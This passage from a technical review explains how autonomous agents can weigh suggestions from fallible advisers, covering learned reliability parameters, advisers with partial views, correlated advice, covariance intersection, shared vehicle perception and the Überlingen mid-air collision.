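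Trusting an adviser too little did less harm than trusting one too much. In RockSample(7,8), taking a poor adviser for a good one lowered the score by 8.6 points compared with using the correct estimate, while taking a good adviser for a poor one lowered it by 1.0. In Tag the two losses were 1.7 and 1.1. The two mistakes were equally harmful in the earlier corridor example, but there the robot had a single choice and heard one piece of advice. An agent that hears a suggestion at every step loses little by being slow to trust a good adviser, because more good suggestions will follow. So a designer who has to guess λ in tasks like these should probably guess low.

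### Learning λ along the way

The last row of the table comes from an agent that doesn't have to guess. It treats the adviser's reliability as one more hidden fact about its surroundings. Its belief covers every combination of a state and a value of λ, with 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 as the possible values, and each suggestion updates both together:

b′(s′, λ′) ∝ p(σ | s′, λ′) · p(o | a, s′) · Σ p(s′, λ′ | s, λ, a) b(s, λ),

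where the sum runs over all the old states and values of λ.

In the example with three actions, the agent gives the first state a probability of 20% and thinks the adviser is equally likely to be random (λ = 0) or excellent (λ = 5). The adviser suggests the first action, which is best in the first state and worst in the second. The agent then raises its probability for the first state to 50% and lowers its probability that the adviser is excellent from 50% to 37%, because a suggestion that conflicts with what the agent already believed is more typical of a random adviser.

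The agent can later check with its own sensors which state is the true one, so nobody has to tell it whether the adviser was right. Its belief that the adviser is excellent rises to 75% if the sensors confirm the first state and falls to almost zero if they confirm the second.

Allowing for a random adviser also weakens the noisy-rational model's assumption that people don't make serious mistakes. When a suggestion looks disastrous, the agent can conclude that the adviser is unreliable, instead of having to conclude that the world is very different from what it thought.

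But this can also lead the agent to dismiss a good adviser. Suppose the agent is wrongly 99% sure of the second state, and an excellent adviser suggests the first action. The agent's belief in the first state rises only to 4%, while its belief that the adviser is excellent falls from 50% to 3%. The more confident the agent is in its mistake, the less it trusts a good adviser who corrects it.

Learning worked very well in the simulations. The agent that learned λ came within 0.1 points of one that had been told the true value, in all nine combinations of three tasks and three advisers. But it had plenty of data, because the adviser spoke at every step and stayed the same from one game to the next. A driverless car that asks for help only now and then, and gets a different remote worker each time, would learn much more slowly.

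The extra hidden variable also makes planning harder, because five values of λ give the agent five times as many combinations to track. Asmar and Kochenderfer limit the added difficulty by separating what the agent can see, such as its own position, from what it has to infer.

### When an adviser gets better or worse

An adviser's λ can change when the adviser gets tired, a camera gets dirty, or one shift replaces another. An agent that assumes λ is constant is slow to notice. In the three-action example, a good suggestion is about three times as likely from an excellent adviser as from a random one. After twenty good suggestions in a row, the odds against the adviser being random are around three billion to one. If the adviser then starts guessing, the agent needs to see a lot of bad advice before it loses that confidence.

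The 2025 paper's remedy is to assume that λ may have changed before each suggestion, with a small probability tₚ, and that any of the other values is then equally likely. With tₚ at 5% and five possible values, the agent gives each value a probability of at least 1.25% before each suggestion. A few surprising suggestions are then enough to change its estimate of λ.

Asmar and Kochenderfer tried this in Tag with an adviser whose λ changed at set points in a long series of games. When the advice got worse, the agent that allowed for λ to change soon recovered to close to the best score achievable with advice that poor. The agent that assumed a fixed λ took longer to recover and lost points in the meantime.

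The drawback is that the agent also forgets things that are still true. Without new suggestions, its belief about λ drifts back towards giving all five values equal probability, which corresponds to an average λ of 3.6. At a tₚ of 5%, even an agent that started out certain gets close to equal probabilities in about 33 steps, when the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event) falls below 0.1. In an experiment where the agent could ask for only one suggestion per game, a game lasted 32 steps on average. By the next game, the agent had forgotten most of what it had learned, and its estimate of λ stayed near the middle of the range.

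The blurring matters when advice is rare but hardly matters when the agent gets a suggestion at every step. In RockSample(7,8) with the poor adviser, allowing for change lowered the score only from 23.6 to 23.3. A smaller tₚ would help, since at 0.5% the forgetting would take about 330 steps, but the agent would be slower to notice a real change.

A better solution would be to tie the changes to events. Asmar and Kochenderfer point out that reliability often changes for identifiable reasons, such as a new operator or different hardware. A robotaxi company knows which of its workers is answering, so its software could keep a separate estimate for each worker and switch estimates at a handover, without needing to forget earlier evidence.

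### Where the assumptions give way

The method assumes that the adviser and the agent have the same goal. The agent interprets suggestions using its own Q values, so if the adviser has a different goal, the agent will mistake the adviser's preference for information about the world. For example, if a passenger suggests leaving the motorway because they want coffee, a car that assumes they want to arrive quickly may infer that there is a traffic jam ahead. Lowering λ makes the car less sure of this inference but doesn't correct its assumption about the passenger's goal. A hostile adviser could exploit the same weakness, and the 2022 paper says that its method is "not resilient to bad actors".

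The method also assumes that each suggestion depends only on the true state, apart from chance errors that are independent from one step to the next. Real advisers act on what they believe, and a mistaken belief tends to last. This matters because the method counts repetition as evidence. The earlier agent was 99% sure of the second state and unsure whether its adviser was random or excellent. If the adviser suggests the first action five times in a row, the agent's belief in the first state climbs to 70%, because a random adviser would rarely be so consistent. A person who has misread the map and keeps repeating the same wrong suggestion would persuade the agent just as well as an adviser who is right. Independence also fails when the adviser is looking at the agent's own camera images, as in the corridor example.

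Asmar and Kochenderfer (2026), in *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, accept that the earlier assumption becomes less reliable when advisers act on their beliefs. In their newer method, which is for teams of software agents, each agent lists the beliefs a teammate could hold, given what the teammate might have observed. It rules out those under which the suggested action would not have been the teammate's best choice, then combines the remaining beliefs with its own. A repeated suggestion should carry less weight under this method, because a single mistaken belief can explain all the repetitions.

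The method worked well when a suggestion revealed a lot. In Dec-Tiger, a two-agent problem, the team scored 58.5, against 59.5 when the agents shared all their observations and 34.3 when one agent decided for both using only its own. In a Mars rover task where the agents began with no idea of the starting state, the corresponding scores were 19.8, 23.9 and 16.4. The team fell short of full sharing there because many different beliefs could lead to the same suggestion. The method also needs a model of the teammate's sensors and decision rule, which is a reasonable requirement for two copies of the same software but a demanding one when the teammate is human.

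A less obvious assumption is that the agent's model contains the true explanation for the suggestion. The pilot can infer high ground because pilots know about high ground, but a car whose software can't represent a contractor directing traffic by hand can't infer one from the suggestion "wait". It will either shift its belief towards some other state that would justify waiting or rate the adviser as less reliable. Lowering the rating is worse, because the car would learn to distrust people in situations where they understand something it doesn't. Shifting to the wrong belief can be harmless. Asmar and Kochenderfer note in the 2022 paper that a changed belief can help even when it is inaccurate, provided that it leads to the right action, as when the car waits for a hidden cyclist who isn't there.

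Finally, none of these experiments had human participants. In the main 2025 tests, the advisers produced suggestions with the same formula the agents used to interpret them, so an agent with the right λ had a perfect model of its adviser. No agent will have a perfect model of a person. The method also helped in a further test where the adviser, a simulated sensor with a limited range, didn't follow the formula, but that adviser was a simple rule too. The simulations show that weighing advice can work much better than obeying it and that λ can be learned when the formula holds, but they can't show how well the formula fits people.

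### Evidence from real people

*HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) is the closest test with human advisers. In it, 36 people each worked alone with a simulated drone that hunted a moving target on the ground. They watched camera views and reported what they saw, for example that the target was north of the farm. The drone treated each report as an imperfect observation and made its own plan. It caught the target in 47.5% of 40 runs without human help and in 78% to 97% of runs with it, depending on whether people could volunteer information, answer the drone's questions or do both.

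These people were reporting facts, so the study supports using human input as evidence but doesn't test the noisy-rational model of suggested actions. The drone also assumed a level of human accuracy instead of learning it. In separate simulations, Burks and colleagues varied the true and assumed accuracy independently, from 30% to 95%. Agents that underestimated accuracy did slightly better on average than agents that overestimated it, which agrees with the pattern in Tag and RockSample.

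Some participants didn't behave like noisy sensors. One thought the drone was spending too long around a town and lied to it to draw it away. This worked, and a later, truthful report helped the drone catch the target. An agent that learns reliability would have counted the lie against this person, even though their judgement was good. The participants who did badly often tried to direct the drone to particular places instead of telling it what they had seen. Many others were frustrated because the drone seemed to ignore them, although it was sometimes flying to cut off the target's escape. People who think an agent is ignoring them may start to exaggerate, which would make their reports less reliable.

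Research on learning how reliable human helpers are goes back at least to *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011). The robot treats help from people nearby as observations of its own state. While it carries out its task, it estimates how often each person is available and how often they are right, without a perfect source to check them against. The estimates came close to the true values. Accuracy here is simpler than λ because it concerns what a person reports, not how good their suggested actions are.

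*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot that learned about real people as it worked with them, in studies with 30 and 28 participants. Each person steered the robot across a frozen lake. The person and the robot could each detect only some of the slippery patches, and sometimes got them wrong. The robot could refuse a move or make a different one, and the person could accept or oppose this. From these reactions, the robot kept updating its estimate of how willing the person was to comply. The adaptive robot improved the team's results and people's trust in it. But an estimate of someone's willingness to comply doesn't measure how reliable their guidance is.

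Another option is to measure people's reliability beforehand. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses four practice problems for which the experimenters already know the right goal. It requests feedback from a person five times on each problem and fits a parameter like λ to the answers. It then uses the fitted value to infer what the person wants in a new problem. The method infers people's goals rather than the state of the world, but a robotaxi company could measure the reliability of its remote staff in a similar way, using recorded scenes with known outcomes.

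None of these studies estimated a real person's λ from suggested actions while the agent was at work. Doing so might take more data than an agent would ordinarily collect. Even with yes-or-no answers, it would take about a hundred to tell a worker who is right 95% of the time from one who is right 99% of the time, and the result would still be wrong about one time in ten. Each answer would also need to be checked against what turned out to be true. A hundred answers about parked vans would be a poor guide to the same worker's reliability on school buses. A company could collect enough answers sooner by pooling them across workers, but it would then know only the workers' average reliability and not how reliable the person answering is.

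## Advisers who see only part of the situation

Even a single worker's average accuracy can mislead if it covers different situations. A remote worker may be right almost every time about what is in front of a car but be guessing about what is round the corner. Unlike random errors, errors from a blind spot occur in the same place every time, so an agent that knows where the blind spot is can allow for them.

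### One reliability figure for two corridors

Suppose a robot again has to choose between two corridors, but now each may be clear or blocked independently of the other. The robot believes the left one is clear with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.7, so without advice it goes right. A person watches the left corridor through a fixed camera and can't see the right one. They always answer correctly about the left corridor, but they guess about the right one and are correct half the time. If the robot asks about each corridor equally often, the person is right 75% of the time.

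A robot that applies the 75% figure to every answer trusts guesses too much and reliable answers too little. If the person says that the right corridor is blocked, the robot lowers its estimate that the corridor is clear from 0.70 to 0.44 and goes left. But the answer was a guess, so the right corridor still has a 70% chance of being clear, and going left cuts the robot's chance of success to 60%. If the person says that the left corridor is blocked, the robot still gives it a 33% chance of being clear, when the actual chance is zero.

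Collecting more answers doesn't help, because it only makes the 75% estimate more precise, and 75% is still wrong for both corridors. It can even make things worse if most of the early questions happen to be about the left corridor, because the robot will learn that the person is nearly always correct and then trust their guesses about the right corridor.

The obvious remedy is to make the reliability estimate depend on the state, so that each corridor has its own. A designer who knows where the camera points can set these estimates directly. An agent that has to learn them takes longer, because it needs enough evidence for each kind of situation.

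Another option is to store each piece of advice with the conditions under which it applies. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent asks an expert for help when it is very unsure what to do. In one example, the agent is low on oxygen and the expert recommends moving up. From then on, the agent favours moving up whenever oxygen is low, whatever else is going on. The advice doesn't apply when the agent has plenty of oxygen. But if the expert had not noticed a danger overhead, the condition would not include it, and the agent would move up into the danger.

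### What silence is worth

Now suppose the robot asks nothing, and the person speaks only when they see that the left corridor is blocked. If the person warns the robot, it goes right, as it would have done anyway. If the person is watching and says nothing, the left corridor must be clear, so the robot should switch to it. This happens 60% of the time and accounts for the entire rise in the robot's overall success rate, from 70% to 88%.

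A robot that updates its belief only when a message arrives stays at 70%. The update rule in the previous section works this way, since the agent leaves out the suggestion term when it receives no suggestion. Leaving out the term is correct only if silence is equally likely in every state.

Silence is weaker evidence that the left corridor is clear if the person might miss a blockage. If they would report one 90% of the time, silence raises the robot's belief that the corridor is clear to 0.94, and the robot succeeds 85% of the time overall. Switching to the left corridor after silence is worthwhile as long as the person would report a blockage there more than about 36% of the time.

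The opposite mistake is to treat silence as approval. Suppose the robot announces that it is going right and hears nothing. If it assumes that the person can see both corridors and would report 90% of blockages, it will raise its estimate of the chance that the right-hand corridor is clear from 70% to 96%, and it may stop watching for obstacles. But the person can't see that corridor, so the chance that it is blocked is still 30%.

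To learn from silence, an agent needs to know what the adviser can see, whether the adviser is watching, and whether a warning would get through. A regular "still watching" signal would help with the last two. A Waymo car can learn almost nothing about the road from the silence of Waymo's remote staff, because they look only when a car requests help.

The information in an adviser's agreement is also easy to overlook. In their 2022 experiments, Asmar and Kochenderfer left the agent's belief unchanged whenever a suggestion matched the action the agent had already chosen. This made a negligible difference in Tag and RockSample, but they thought updating on agreement would probably be critical in other settings.

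### A sensor with a short range

In 2025, Asmar and Kochenderfer tested an adviser with a partial view in Tag, a game in which an agent chases an opponent it usually can't see. The adviser, a simulated external sensor, suggested north, west or east only when the opponent was within two cells of the corresponding wall and the agent was outside that area. The agent had to use a turn to request each suggestion, and the opponent kept moving during that turn.

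| Agent | Average reward | Requests per game |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no advice | −10.77 | 0 |
| Assumes λ = 1 | −9.11 | 1.11 |
| Assumes λ = 5 | −7.53 | 3.72 |
| Learns λ, assuming it is constant | −7.46 | 3.75 |
| Learns λ, allowing for change | −7.35 | 3.10 |

All four advised agents used the noisy-rational model to interpret the sensor's suggestions, although the sensor didn't follow that model. The agent that assumed its adviser was poor rarely asked for suggestions and gained the least.

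In a separate test, the agent that allowed for change scored −7.41 when its adviser could see the whole grid and had a true λ of 5. A sensor that worked only near three walls therefore helped about as much as a good adviser with a full view, probably because the opponent runs away from the agent and often ends up near a wall, where the sensor works. A sensor that covered the same number of cells in the middle of the grid might have helped much less.

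The agents may also have missed information in unanswered requests. Silence is evidence that the opponent isn't near those walls, at least when the agent itself is well away from them. But the noisy-rational formula assigns all the probability to possible suggestions and none to silence, so an agent that relies on it alone learns nothing from an unanswered request. Modeling the sensor's range would probably have raised the scores further.

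### Knowing half of the rocks

Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022) tested advisers with incomplete knowledge in RockSample(8,4), where a robot looks for good rocks and loses a point each time it uses its sensor. Each adviser suggested actions based on its beliefs about the rocks, but the agents treated the suggestions as if the adviser could see the true state.

| What the adviser believes at the start | Reward, naive follower | Reward, agent that weighs advice (λ = 1) |
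|---|---|---|
| Sure about the good rocks, 50–50 about the bad ones | 16.0 | 15.4 |
| Sure about the bad rocks, 50–50 about the good ones | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| 75% confident of the truth about every rock | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| 50–50 about every rock | 10.1 | 10.1 |

Of the first two advisers, the one who knew the good rocks raised the robot's score by about two to three points more than the one who knew the bad rocks. Half of the rocks are good on average, so both advisers know equally many and would have the same overall accuracy. But the adviser who knows the good rocks can send the robot straight to those worth sampling. The other can only rule rocks out, so the robot probably still has to check the rest.

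The last adviser began with the same belief as the robot. It never disagreed with the robot, and the score was about the same as without advice.

Obeying even the least informed adviser did no harm in these tests, because no adviser started out knowing less than the robot. The advisers were unsure about some rocks but not confidently wrong about any. People with a limited view can be confidently wrong, for example if they assume that a corridor they can't see is like the one they can see.

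### Two people who each know one corner

An adviser may also know less about places farther away. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) therefore gives less weight to advice about places farther from the one the adviser knows. The agent uses reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error from rewards, to cross a grid that represents a frozen lake without falling into a hole.

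Before the agent starts, an adviser scores some of the cells from −2 for a hole to +2 for the goal. The method turns each score into three numbers that add up to one: belief that the cell is good (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). The uncertainty rises steadily from 0 at the adviser's own corner to 1 at the opposite corner, and the score determines how the rest is split between b and d. The method then adjusts the agent's initial probability of moving into that cell from each neighbouring one. Although Dagenais and David describe this step in the terms of a system called subjective logic, it comes to the same thing as updating the odds:

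new odds = old odds × (b + u) / (d + u).

Finally, the method rescales the probabilities of the four moves so that they add up to one. For a hole, b is zero and d + u is one, so the odds of stepping into it are multiplied by u, and advice with u = 1 has no effect. In a small example, the agent starts with a 25% chance of each move. Advice about a hole with u = 0.5 lowers the chance of stepping into it from a neighbouring cell to 16%. Advice about a more distant hole, with u = 0.83, lowers it only to 22%.

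In the main experiment, the lake had 144 cells, a fifth of them holes. The agent tried to cross it 10,000 times, learning as it went. Without advice, it reached the goal about 607 times, averaged over 30 runs. The table shows how often it reached the goal with two human advisers in opposite corners.

| Position of the two advisers | Each scores 10% of the cells | Each scores 5% of the cells |
|---|---|---|
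| At the start and the goal | 7,552 | 5,544 |
| In the other two corners | 4,925 | 2,868 |

Advisers at the start and the goal helped more because they were most certain about places the agent had to pass through. Good advice near the start let the agent survive long enough in its early attempts to explore the rest of the lake. As with the sensor in Tag, how much partial advice helped depended on whether the adviser could see the places that mattered.

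But these experiments provide little evidence about what happens when an adviser is wrong. The human advisers labelled holes and the goal correctly, and partial knowledge meant that they gave no advice about cells too far from their corner. The tests therefore show what an agent gains from a few correct facts with different weights, but not whether distance predicts when a real person will make mistakes. Dagenais and David also acknowledge that they had tried out advising strategies themselves, which may have influenced the results.

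Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, ran a similar experiment with one of themselves as the only adviser. They set the same uncertainty, u, for all the advice. Advice clearly helped when u was 0.4 or lower, but the gain was not statistically significant at 0.6 and above. At u = 0.6, an adviser who scored 10% of the cells still raised the average number of successes from 698 to 3,489, so results must have varied a great deal from run to run.

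The 2025 paper also points out that advisers can be expert in a type of object as well as in a place. Someone might recognise holes anywhere on the lake but be unable to recognise the goal. Distance would be the wrong measure of that person's uncertainty, as it would be for the advisers who knew only good rocks or only bad ones.

### When the agent lacks the adviser's concepts

So far the adviser and the agent have described the situation in the same terms, even if they saw different parts of it. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, study an agent that doesn't know some relevant factors exist, and so can misunderstand even an adviser who is never wrong.

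In one of their examples, an agent prescribes a drug and a senior pharmacologist objects because the patient has a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. Suppose the agent is a computer program that records only each patient's illness. It prescribes drug A to a patient with the trait, and the pharmacologist says that drug B would have been better. The program infers that B is better for everyone with this illness. It later gives B to a patient with the same illness but without the trait, and the pharmacologist says that A would have been better. Both statements are true, but they seem to contradict each other because the program's records for the two patients are identical.

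In the model, a state is a list of variables, and the agent begins with only some of the variables and some of the possible actions. The expert knows all of them. When the expert recommends a different action for the last step, the agent can be certain that this action is better in at least one situation that fits the agent's description. It also provisionally assumes that the action is better in every such situation.

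When two working assumptions conflict, the agent infers that it is missing a variable. It asks the expert for a variable that differed between the two occasions, and the expert names one. The agent then drops the working assumption but keeps the conclusion that was certain. It also asks about missing variables when the ones it knows can't explain the rewards it has received. When it discovers a new variable, it uses what it has already learned as a starting point.

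An agent that was learning λ would respond to the same contradiction by trusting the pharmacologist less, which is always a mistake if the pharmacologist is infallible. If the adviser is fallible, the agent has to consider both adviser error and a missing variable. Suppose the adviser is right 95% of the time, and the agent initially sees a 5% chance that some missing variable reverses the best choice between the two patients. The contradiction raises that chance to 33%. The adviser probably made a mistake, but a missing variable is now likely enough to be worth asking about.

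Innes and Lascarides tested the method in two simulated tasks. In the smaller one, a robot that fetches coffee knew about only one of six variables and one of four actions at the start. The larger one, a factory task, had 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action, and the agent started out knowing about one variable and four actions. In both tasks the agent learned to act optimally, and it learned faster when it kept its earlier knowledge than when it started again after each discovery.

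They also proved that the agent's average shortfall from the best possible performance eventually falls to or below the level the expert tolerates. The proof assumes that every variable affects the best choice in at least one situation. Because the expert offers corrections only while the shortfall exceeds this level, its silence means that the agent is doing well enough, though the agent may still be missing something. With a very tolerant expert, the coffee robot typically never found out that it could pick up an umbrella. This made little difference to its performance in this task, but such an expert could also fail to mention a rare danger that hardly affected average performance.

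The method assumes an expert who has complete knowledge, makes no mistakes and shares a formal language with the agent. An adviser with a partial view may also lack some of the concepts and so be unable to name the missing variable. The method also assumes that the agent can observe a variable once it learns that the variable exists. That is a big assumption for a driverless car, because telling its software that a contractor's hand signals matter would not enable it to read them.

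### When the adviser acts on something the agent never sees

Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Human-Assisted Agent for Sequential Decision-Making*, show that when an agent will never observe the missing factor, it can use an adviser's choice as a proxy for that factor, even if the choice itself is bad.

In their simulated example, a physician sees a patient regularly and decides each time whether to give a drug. The hospital records the patient's corticosteroid level but, for privacy reasons, not the patient's state of mind or wealth, which also affect whether the drug works. The physician reacts to these two unrecorded factors in the wrong way and always chooses the less effective option.

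The table shows the chance of a good health score at one visit, calculated from the probabilities in the paper and assuming that the four combinations of the hidden factors are equally common.

| Recorded corticosteroid level | Copy the physician | Ignore the physician | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 55% | 85% |
| High | 15% | 45% | 75% |

A program that replaces the physician observes only the corticosteroid level. At either level, giving the drug works as well on average as withholding it, so the program can do no better than chance. A program that copies the physician does worse than chance. But a program that receives the physician's choice before acting can choose the opposite, and so benefit from the hidden factors without observing them.

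Over 250 simulated episodes, a program that used the physician's choice in this way earned a total reward of 20,211, compared with 13,076 for one that replaced the physician. An agent using the noisy-rational model would have missed this gain, because even at λ = 0 it would only ignore the physician, not do the opposite.

Zhang and Bareinboim address this by adding the physician's intended choice to the program's description of the state. The program then learns which action works best for each combination of corticosteroid level and intended choice. To collect the data, it notes what the physician intends, sometimes carries out a randomly chosen action instead, and records the result. It can learn the effects of taking the intended action just by watching the physician.

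This simple version fails if the hidden factors also influence the recorded state, because earlier visits then contain information that the latest one doesn't. In that case, Zhang and Bareinboim treat the physician's choice as an observation in a POMDP, much as Asmar and Kochenderfer treat a suggestion. But Asmar and Kochenderfer assume that the adviser is more likely to suggest good actions, while Zhang and Bareinboim's program needs a model of how this physician actually chooses in each state.

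They also prove that a person who observes nothing beyond what the program observes cannot improve a program that already acts optimally on its own information, so the person can be replaced without reducing performance. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, develop the idea into a general rule for decisions that take an agent's initial intention into account, and formalise the trade-off between optimality and autonomy. In the hospital example, the program performs best only if a physician keeps making a decision at every visit.

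The main practical difficulty is running the random trials. A hospital would need a strong reason to override its physicians at random, and a robotaxi company can't order random manoeuvres in traffic. The company could run the trials in simulation, but the simulation would have to include whatever its remote staff are reacting to, and the company doesn't know what that is.

The method also depends on the adviser's habits staying the same. A physician who discovers that the program reverses every decision may start choosing differently, perhaps by asking for the opposite of what they want. These new choices would be a good guide to treatment, but the program would still reverse them.

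## Several advisers: shared errors and contradictory instructions

An agent with two advisers has to judge both how reliable each one is and how they are related. The second adviser may add no information if the two agree. If they disagree, the agent has to resolve the conflict, and another agent nearby may be resolving the same one differently.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a robot starts with even odds on which of two corridors is clear, and two advisers, each right 80% of the time, both say it is the right-hand one. One report alone would raise the odds to 4 to 1. If the advisers make their mistakes independently, the two reports together raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the second adviser always copies the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second adviser copies half the time and otherwise checks independently, the odds are 6 to 1, or about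 86%.

Double counting can change what the agent does. Suppose the earlier robot, which gave the left corridor a 70% chance of being clear, hears "right" from three advisers who are each correct 60% of the time. If the advisers are independent, the chance for the left corridor falls to 41% and the robot should switch. If all three got their answer from the same old map, the chance falls only to 61% and the robot should carry on. A robot that wrongly assumes independence in the second case will switch, and succeed 39% of the time instead of 61%.

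The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists reused maps among the cases in which robots combine estimates without knowing how the errors are linked, and become overconfident if they assume the errors are unrelated. People share sources too, for example when two remote workers watch the same camera feed.

An adviser may also repeat what the agent told it. Suppose the robot reports that it is 70% sure of the left corridor, and a second robot, which knows nothing about the corridors, adopts that figure and sends it back. If the first robot treats the reply as independent evidence, its confidence rises to 84%. After another round it reaches 97%, although neither robot has observed anything new. They could prevent this by exchanging only their own observations, or by labelling each piece of information with its source.

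If advisers answer the same test questions, a company can measure how often they are wrong together. Suppose two remote workers are each wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of questions, and the odds that they were right when they agreed would be 361 to 1. If tests show that both are wrong on 3% of questions, those odds are only 31 to 1, not much better than the 19 to 1 for one worker. In the earlier school bus example, one "No" left a 32% chance that the signals were active. A second "No" would cut that to about 2% if the workers' errors were independent, but only to 22.5% if they overlapped this much.

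### Combining estimates when the link is unknown

Often nobody has measured the overlap. For numerical estimates such as positions, engineers can then use covariance intersection, a rule that stays safe however the errors are linked. It works with variance, the average squared error. If two estimates x₁ and x₂ have variances P₁ and P₂, the combined variance P and estimate x are

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

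x = P · [w·x₁/P₁ + (1 − w)·x₂/P₂],

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The usual rule for independent estimates leaves out both weights, and so counts each estimate in full.

Suppose two sensors both put an obstacle 10 metres away, each with a variance of 1 square metre. The rule for independent estimates gives a combined variance of 0.5. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with the same variances in which covariance intersection doesn't improve precision. The variance stays at 1, which is correct if one sensor is copying the other. A robot that keeps three standard deviations away from the obstacle would allow 3 metres with covariance intersection and about 2.1 metres with the rule for independent estimates.

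With a single quantity, the best w selects the better estimate. The method is more useful when advisers are good at different things. Suppose one measures a pedestrian's position accurately along the road and another does so across the road. In two dimensions the rule uses matrices instead of single variances, but here we can apply it to each direction separately, with the same w for both.

| Estimate | Variance along the road | Variance across the road |
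|---|---|---|
| First adviser alone | 1 | 4 |
| Second adviser alone | 4 | 1 |
| Both, by covariance intersection (w = ½) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Both, assuming independence | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Covariance intersection lowers the total variance from 5 to 3.2. If the advisers really are independent, the agent could have reached 1.6, and the difference is due to the rule's caution. *State Estimation* (2026) attributes this pessimism to the rule treating all the data as totally correlated, which prevents it from exploiting whatever is independent in them.

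*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states that the combined estimate is guaranteed to be safe only if neither adviser understates its own error. An adviser that claims to be accurate to a metre but is regularly off by five metres will still mislead the agent.

An agent that knows something about how its advisers' errors are correlated can be less cautious. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) describes the general approach, which is to find an error bound that holds for every correlation the agent considers possible. Ruling out some correlations can tighten the bound, so measuring the overlap between advisers may be worthwhile.

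### Cars that share what they see

Vehicles and roadside units can exchange sensor data, so a car can detect a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. They may send raw measurements, partly processed data or a finished list of objects. In tests on recorded traffic, *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) found that a car tracked other cars better, and confused one with another much less often, when it combined its own tracks with those of a roadside unit.

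But sharing can also introduce errors that a car would not have made alone. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, compared cars' own detections with shared ones in the same scenes. They call an error misleading when the car alone perceived the scene correctly but sharing made it miss an object, put it in the wrong place or detect one that didn't exist. They attribute these errors to inaccurate shared data or faulty methods of combining the data. They also found that the systems coped poorly with communication interference in a driving simulator, and that more perception errors could lead to more driving violations.

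Delay quickly makes a reported position inaccurate. Researchers usually count a detection as correct if the box the system draws around an object overlaps the true box enough. They measure overlap by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. For a 4.5-metre car travelling at 50 km/h, the overlap falls below 0.7, the stricter common threshold, when the position is about 60 milliseconds old, unless the system corrects for the movement. After 500 milliseconds the old position is almost 7 metres behind the car, so the boxes no longer overlap and the receiving car may record two vehicles where there is one.

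In examples from *EgoRefine* (2026), several existing methods misplaced vehicles, missed them or drew them twice with delays of 200 and 400 milliseconds, especially in crowded areas. Methods that correct for delay do better. *DATA* (2025) reports a detection score of 75.6% for its own method at a delay of 500 milliseconds, against 72.2% and 71.5% for two others. In *CoST* (2025), sharing either raw data or finished object lists worked notably worse once there was a delay. These results compare sharing methods with one another, so they don't show the delay at which a car would do better to ignore the shared data.

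Misalignment is a separate problem, because a car that is wrong about its own position or heading will also misplace everything it reports. *GeoScaffold* (2026) tests typical errors of up to 0.6 metres in position and 0.6 degrees in heading. A heading error of 0.6 degrees shifts an object 50 metres away by about half a metre. *Defer to Plan* (2026) describes a driving system that gives misaligned roadside data less weight. Under the largest errors tested, the average error in its predicted path rose from 0.599 to 0.623 metres, while a rival system's rose from 0.618 to 0.652. Reducing the weight seems to help, though the two increases differ by only about a centimetre.

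Extra information shouldn't hurt an agent with the right probabilities, so if shared data mislead the car, the system trusted them too much or combined them badly. A simple protection would be to let shared data add objects to the car's picture of its surroundings but never remove one the car itself has detected. The car would then brake more often for objects that aren't there.

### The collision over Überlingen

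On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Like an agent with several advisers, the pilots received contradictory instructions from a controller on the ground and a computer on board. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, reconstructs what happened from flight recorders, radio and radar.

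A Tupolev passenger jet was flying west and a Boeing cargo jet north, both at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. He was working at two desks with radar screens at different scales, and a late Airbus was taking up most of his attention. Technical work had turned off the automatic conflict warnings on his screen, and he didn't know this. The main telephone lines were off too. A controller in Karlsruhe, who saw the danger two minutes before the collision, tried eleven times to call him.

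Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. It first warns of traffic. If there is still a risk of collision, it issues a "resolution advisory", and the two aircraft's systems coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
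| 36 | The Tupolev starts down; TCAS issues "climb" to its crew and "descend" to the Boeing crew |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on this flight pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

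The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS instructions would also have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The controller could not know what TCAS had issued, because the system didn't send its instructions to the ground. His radar picture also refreshed only every 12 seconds.

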